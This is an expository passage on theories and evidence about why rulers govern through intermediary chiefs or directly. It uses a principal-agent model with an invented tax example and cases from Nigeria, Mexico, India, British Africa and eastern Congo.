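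## Theories and tests of how much power intermediaries keep

A government that rules a district through a chief saves the cost of its own staff but gives up some revenue and control. Economists treat this as a problem of delegation. In a 1986 model by Jean Tirole, a principal wants an agent to work hard but cannot observe the agent's effort, so he hires a better-informed supervisor. The agent may then bribe the supervisor to keep quiet. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* applies this model to conquered villages, with the ruler as principal, the villagers as agent and the chief as supervisor.

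The chief is useful to the ruler because he knows who owes tax, but that knowledge also lets him hide people from the ruler in return for gifts. To keep him honest, the ruler has to pay him at least as much as the villagers would.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a district has 1,000 households, each owing £1 in tax, and a touring officer knows of 600 of them. Under direct rule, the government collects £600 and spends £300 on clerks and police, so it has £300 left.

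The chief could collect from all 1,000 households. He needs £300 for his court, police and living costs. He could hide the 400 households the officer doesn't know about and take half a pound from each, so the government has to pay him another £200 to make honesty worthwhile. That leaves the government £500, so it keeps the chief. A census then raises the number of households the officer knows about to 900.

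| Situation | Left under direct rule | Left when the chief collects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the census | £600 − £300 = £300 | £1,000 − £300 − £200 = £500 |
| After the census, chief's pay unchanged | £900 − £300 = £600 | £500 |
| After the census, chief's pay reduced | £600 | £1,000 − £300 − £50 = £650 |
| After new schools make clerks plentiful and cheaper | £900 − £200 = £700 | £650 |

The census makes direct rule better than the original bargain. But the chief can now hide only 100 households, so £50 is enough to keep him honest. Better information may therefore leave a chief in office on worse terms. Something similar happened in Northern Nigeria, where British officers assessed the villages and the government later replaced the emirs' percentages with salaries.

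In the example, the government gains by dismissing the chief only once clerks are cheap. Even then, the risk of revolt could make it better to keep him. If dismissing him created a one-in-ten chance each year of a revolt that cost £1,000 to suppress, the average cost would be £100 a year. Direct rule would then leave the government £600, less than the chief brings in.

The risk of revolt also mattered in Mexico. According to Garfias and Sellars (2017), Spain first relied there on the *encomienda*, a grant that let its holder take taxes and labor from the local population. They found that the population collapse, which made direct rule safer for the Crown, had a larger effect where the threat of rebellion had been high, as the model predicts. The effect was also larger where the elites could earn more elsewhere, presumably because they had less reason to fight for their grants. Most grant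 holders were Spanish settlers, however, so the case is weaker evidence about native rulers.

### Existing states and indirect rule

Gerring and colleagues argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that an outside power is more likely to rule indirectly where the subject people already have a centralized government. An empire can govern a whole territory through one agreement with a king who has his own judges and tax collectors, but it would need a separate agreement with each independent village. They tested the theory on the age of imperialism and on relations between national and regional governments today.

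The contrast between the emirates of Northern Nigeria and the villages of the southeast fits this theory well. Müller-Crepon found the same pattern in eight British colonies but not in French ones. He attributes the difference to French administrations following a more centralized plan, having a republican ideology that favored changing African societies, and having more staff and money. The theory is therefore better at explaining where indirect rule was practical than whether a particular empire would choose it.

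Centralized states could also be dangerous for the British to leave intact. Bolt and Gardner, in *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions*, note that the British often strengthened the rivals of states that resisted them, such as the Asante kingdom in the Gold Coast. When the Yoruba city of Ibadan did not cooperate, officials tried to restore the former supremacy of its neighbor Oyo. A strong government helped a ruler keep his power only if he would work with the British.

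### Taxes, borders and resistance in South Asia

Naseemullah and Staniland argue that a single scale from direct to indirect rule hides differences in what the government wanted from each place. Suzerain rule left the most power to the intermediary, usually a prince, while hybrid rule made tribal leaders share it with British agents. De jure rule gave landlords no formal autonomy, but they often had power in practice.

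Naseemullah and Staniland expect suzerain rule where land yielded too little tax to pay for administration. In Orissa, in eastern India, the British governed about half the territory directly and left the rest, the princely states, to local chieftains. In 1935 the land tax averaged 389 rupees per square mile in the British districts and 157 in the princely states. This fits the argument, but the figures date from about 130 years after the British took over, so the type of government may have affected how much tax the land yielded.

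A comparison of Madras and the United Provinces shows how much work landlords saved the government. In 1910–11 each province raised about 65 million rupees in tax from a similar area of farmland. Officials in Madras, who mostly dealt with farmers directly, took 1.8 million legal actions to recover unpaid tax. In the United Provinces, where landlords collected from the farmers, officials took 216,000. This count excludes whatever the landlords did to make farmers pay, so farmers there did not necessarily face less pressure.

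On the Afghan border, the British cared more about security than revenue. They wanted a buffer against Russia but found it too costly to subdue the heavily armed tribes, so they used political agents and local militias alongside tribal leaders. In the south, after four wars against Mysore, they left it as a smaller princely state because they wanted to avoid another expensive war.

### Native Authorities in 1948

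Bolt and Gardner used Lord Hailey's surveys to compare local governments in Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Nyasaland and Kenya. Just over half of the Africans under British rule lived in these four colonies. The data cover 361 areas with a Native Treasury, whose populations varied widely.

| Colony | Treasury areas | Smallest population | Average population | Largest population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Coast | 91 | 1,587 | 37,685 | 378,586 |
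| Nyasaland | 17 | 15,593 | 140,708 | 323,923 |
| Kenya | 27 | 15,341 | 168,470 | 633,568 |
| Nigeria | 226 | 3,273 | 153,796 | 2,882,414 |

Local revenue averaged 39 pence a head but ranged from 0.21 pence to 272. The highest figure, from Effiduasi in the Gold Coast, is an outlier, and the next highest was 187. Areas that grew cash crops collected about 10 pence more per person than others, and areas far from large cities collected less.

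Even after adjusting for economic differences, authorities that set their own budgets collected about 17 pence more per person than those whose budgets the district officer helped to set. Self-government may have made people more willing to pay, but the colonial government also gave more freedom to authorities that already had money. According to a 1937 memorandum in Nyasaland, officials would hand over a public service only if the Native Authority's budget could fully pay for it.

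Local governments also differed in how they spent their budgets. In 1947 Kenya's North Kavirondo council devoted about 30 percent of its spending to education, almost as much to farming services, and 9 percent each to health and administration. The Mlange authority in Nyasaland spent 47 percent on administration, and the District Commissioner wrote that this did not "leave much" for anything else.

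People's power to dismiss their chiefs varied just as much. People had removed a chief in two-thirds of the Gold Coast authorities, but in none of the Kenyan ones. Across the four colonies, people could remove the chief in 28 percent of the authorities with usable answers. North Kavirondo's school spending suggests that public services could be good without this power, at least where a council controlled the money. Authorities with removable chiefs raised slightly more revenue, but the difference could be due to chance.

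Bolt and Gardner conclude that Africans had more influence on colonial institutions than historians often acknowledge. They cite the Kassena, Nankanni and Builsa peoples of the northern Gold Coast, who resisted British attempts to unite them under one Native Authority. The removals of chiefs point to a different kind of bargaining power, since they gave people influence over their chief but not necessarily over the governor. A community might replace an unpopular chief and still owe the same tax. An emir could bargain with the British while his subjects had little influence over him.

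### Chiefs and armed groups in eastern Congo

Colonial records seldom show one place moving from indirect to direct rule year by year. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* tracks such changes in 106 villages in North Kivu, where armed groups have ruled on and off since the 1990s. In 2015 researchers asked villagers and local experts to say who had collected taxes, judged disputes and recruited fighters each time a group took control. They recorded 249 periods of rule by 41 groups, including the Congolese army and police. These periods lasted about four years on average.

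The table shows how often the chief did each job. The first three jobs are measured in different ways, but the figures for taxes, justice and campaigns describe the first year of a group's rule.

| Chief's task | All groups | Local militias | Foreign or foreign-backed groups | Army and police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized the head tax | 68% | 81% | 82% | 19% |
| Administered the village | 26% | 16% | 10% | 77% |
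| Judged disputes | 23% | 21% | 13% | 45% |
| Campaigned to win support for the group | 25% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Recruited fighters | 16% | 3% | 30% | 2% |

The Mayi-Mayi Padiri, a militia in neighboring South Kivu, often used both methods at once. It posted soldiers at each mine to collect taxes but usually let the chiefs collect household taxes.

The researchers expected groups to delegate more to powerful chiefs. They measured a chief's power by factors such as his family, enthronement, management skills and the supernatural powers people believed he had. On average, more than half of respondents said their chief could control rain or protect people from theft. Because these ratings were subjective, they also estimated power from facts such as how long a chief had reigned and whether he was related to his predecessor.

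Groups left more governing to powerful chiefs, especially judging disputes and running village administration. This link was statistically weak when chiefs' power was measured with the full ratings, but clearer with the estimate based on facts. Neither measure predicted who collected taxes. Groups also delegated more to chiefs who shared the villagers' ethnicity and less to chiefs who shared the group's own. A chief of the group's own ethnicity probably gave it little legitimacy it did not already have.

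Over time, the groups took over more of the government. They began judging disputes themselves and added their own tolls, market taxes and mill taxes. Chiefs campaigned for the groups less and less. The researchers think the early campaigns had made the groups more acceptable, while experience had taught them how to run a village. A chief who helped a group gain acceptance could therefore make himself easier to replace.

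The study calls indirect rule temporary because a chief's loyalty is always doubtful, so a ruler who no longer needs his knowledge or standing has reason to do without him. The evidence that rulers do this is stronger for justice than for taxes. Chiefs went on collecting taxes for the groups, and if anything collected slightly more. The groups had added a second set of taxes but left the first to the chiefs.

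### Does indirect rule last?

Many arrangements lasted much longer than the study's conclusion suggests. Hyderabad's alliance with the British began in 1798, and its rulers kept the state until India took it over in 1948. The British seemed to be moving India toward direct rule through annexation by lapse, but the revolt of 1857 made them stop. The Ottomans governed Christians partly through Christian clergy for centuries, and gave two of the patriarchs more power in the late seventeenth century.

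British Africa also moved in the opposite direction from the Congolese villages, as colonial governments gave Native Authorities more money and more services to run from the 1930s. By the end of colonial rule, local governments accounted for over 20 percent of public spending in Nigeria and Uganda. Zaria's native administration received about £3,000 from the general tax in the first years of Lugard's system and kept £74,000 in the late 1940s, an increase far larger than inflation can explain.

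Staffing is probably one reason for the difference. An armed group that occupied a village could learn about it by living there and had enough men to enforce its decisions. A British officer in Nigeria had more than 50,000 people to govern, so he could use what he learned to supervise a chief but could not do the chief's work himself. Armed groups also held a village for an average of four years, which was seldom long enough to show whether direct rule would last.

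Even an experienced ruler can still face political resistance when dismissing chiefs. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997, wanted to govern the country directly and issued decrees to abolish customary authority in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He had far more money and men than any village militia, but resistance was so widespread that he abandoned the reforms.

Independent India and Pakistan abolished suzerain rule, but Naseemullah and Staniland show that hybrid rule survived on their frontiers. Pakistan kept a light military presence in the tribal agencies on the Afghan border until about 2004, when the army moved in under American pressure to pursue militants. After heavy losses, the government went back to making deals with some local leaders. It formally merged the agencies into the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in 2018, more than seventy years after independence.
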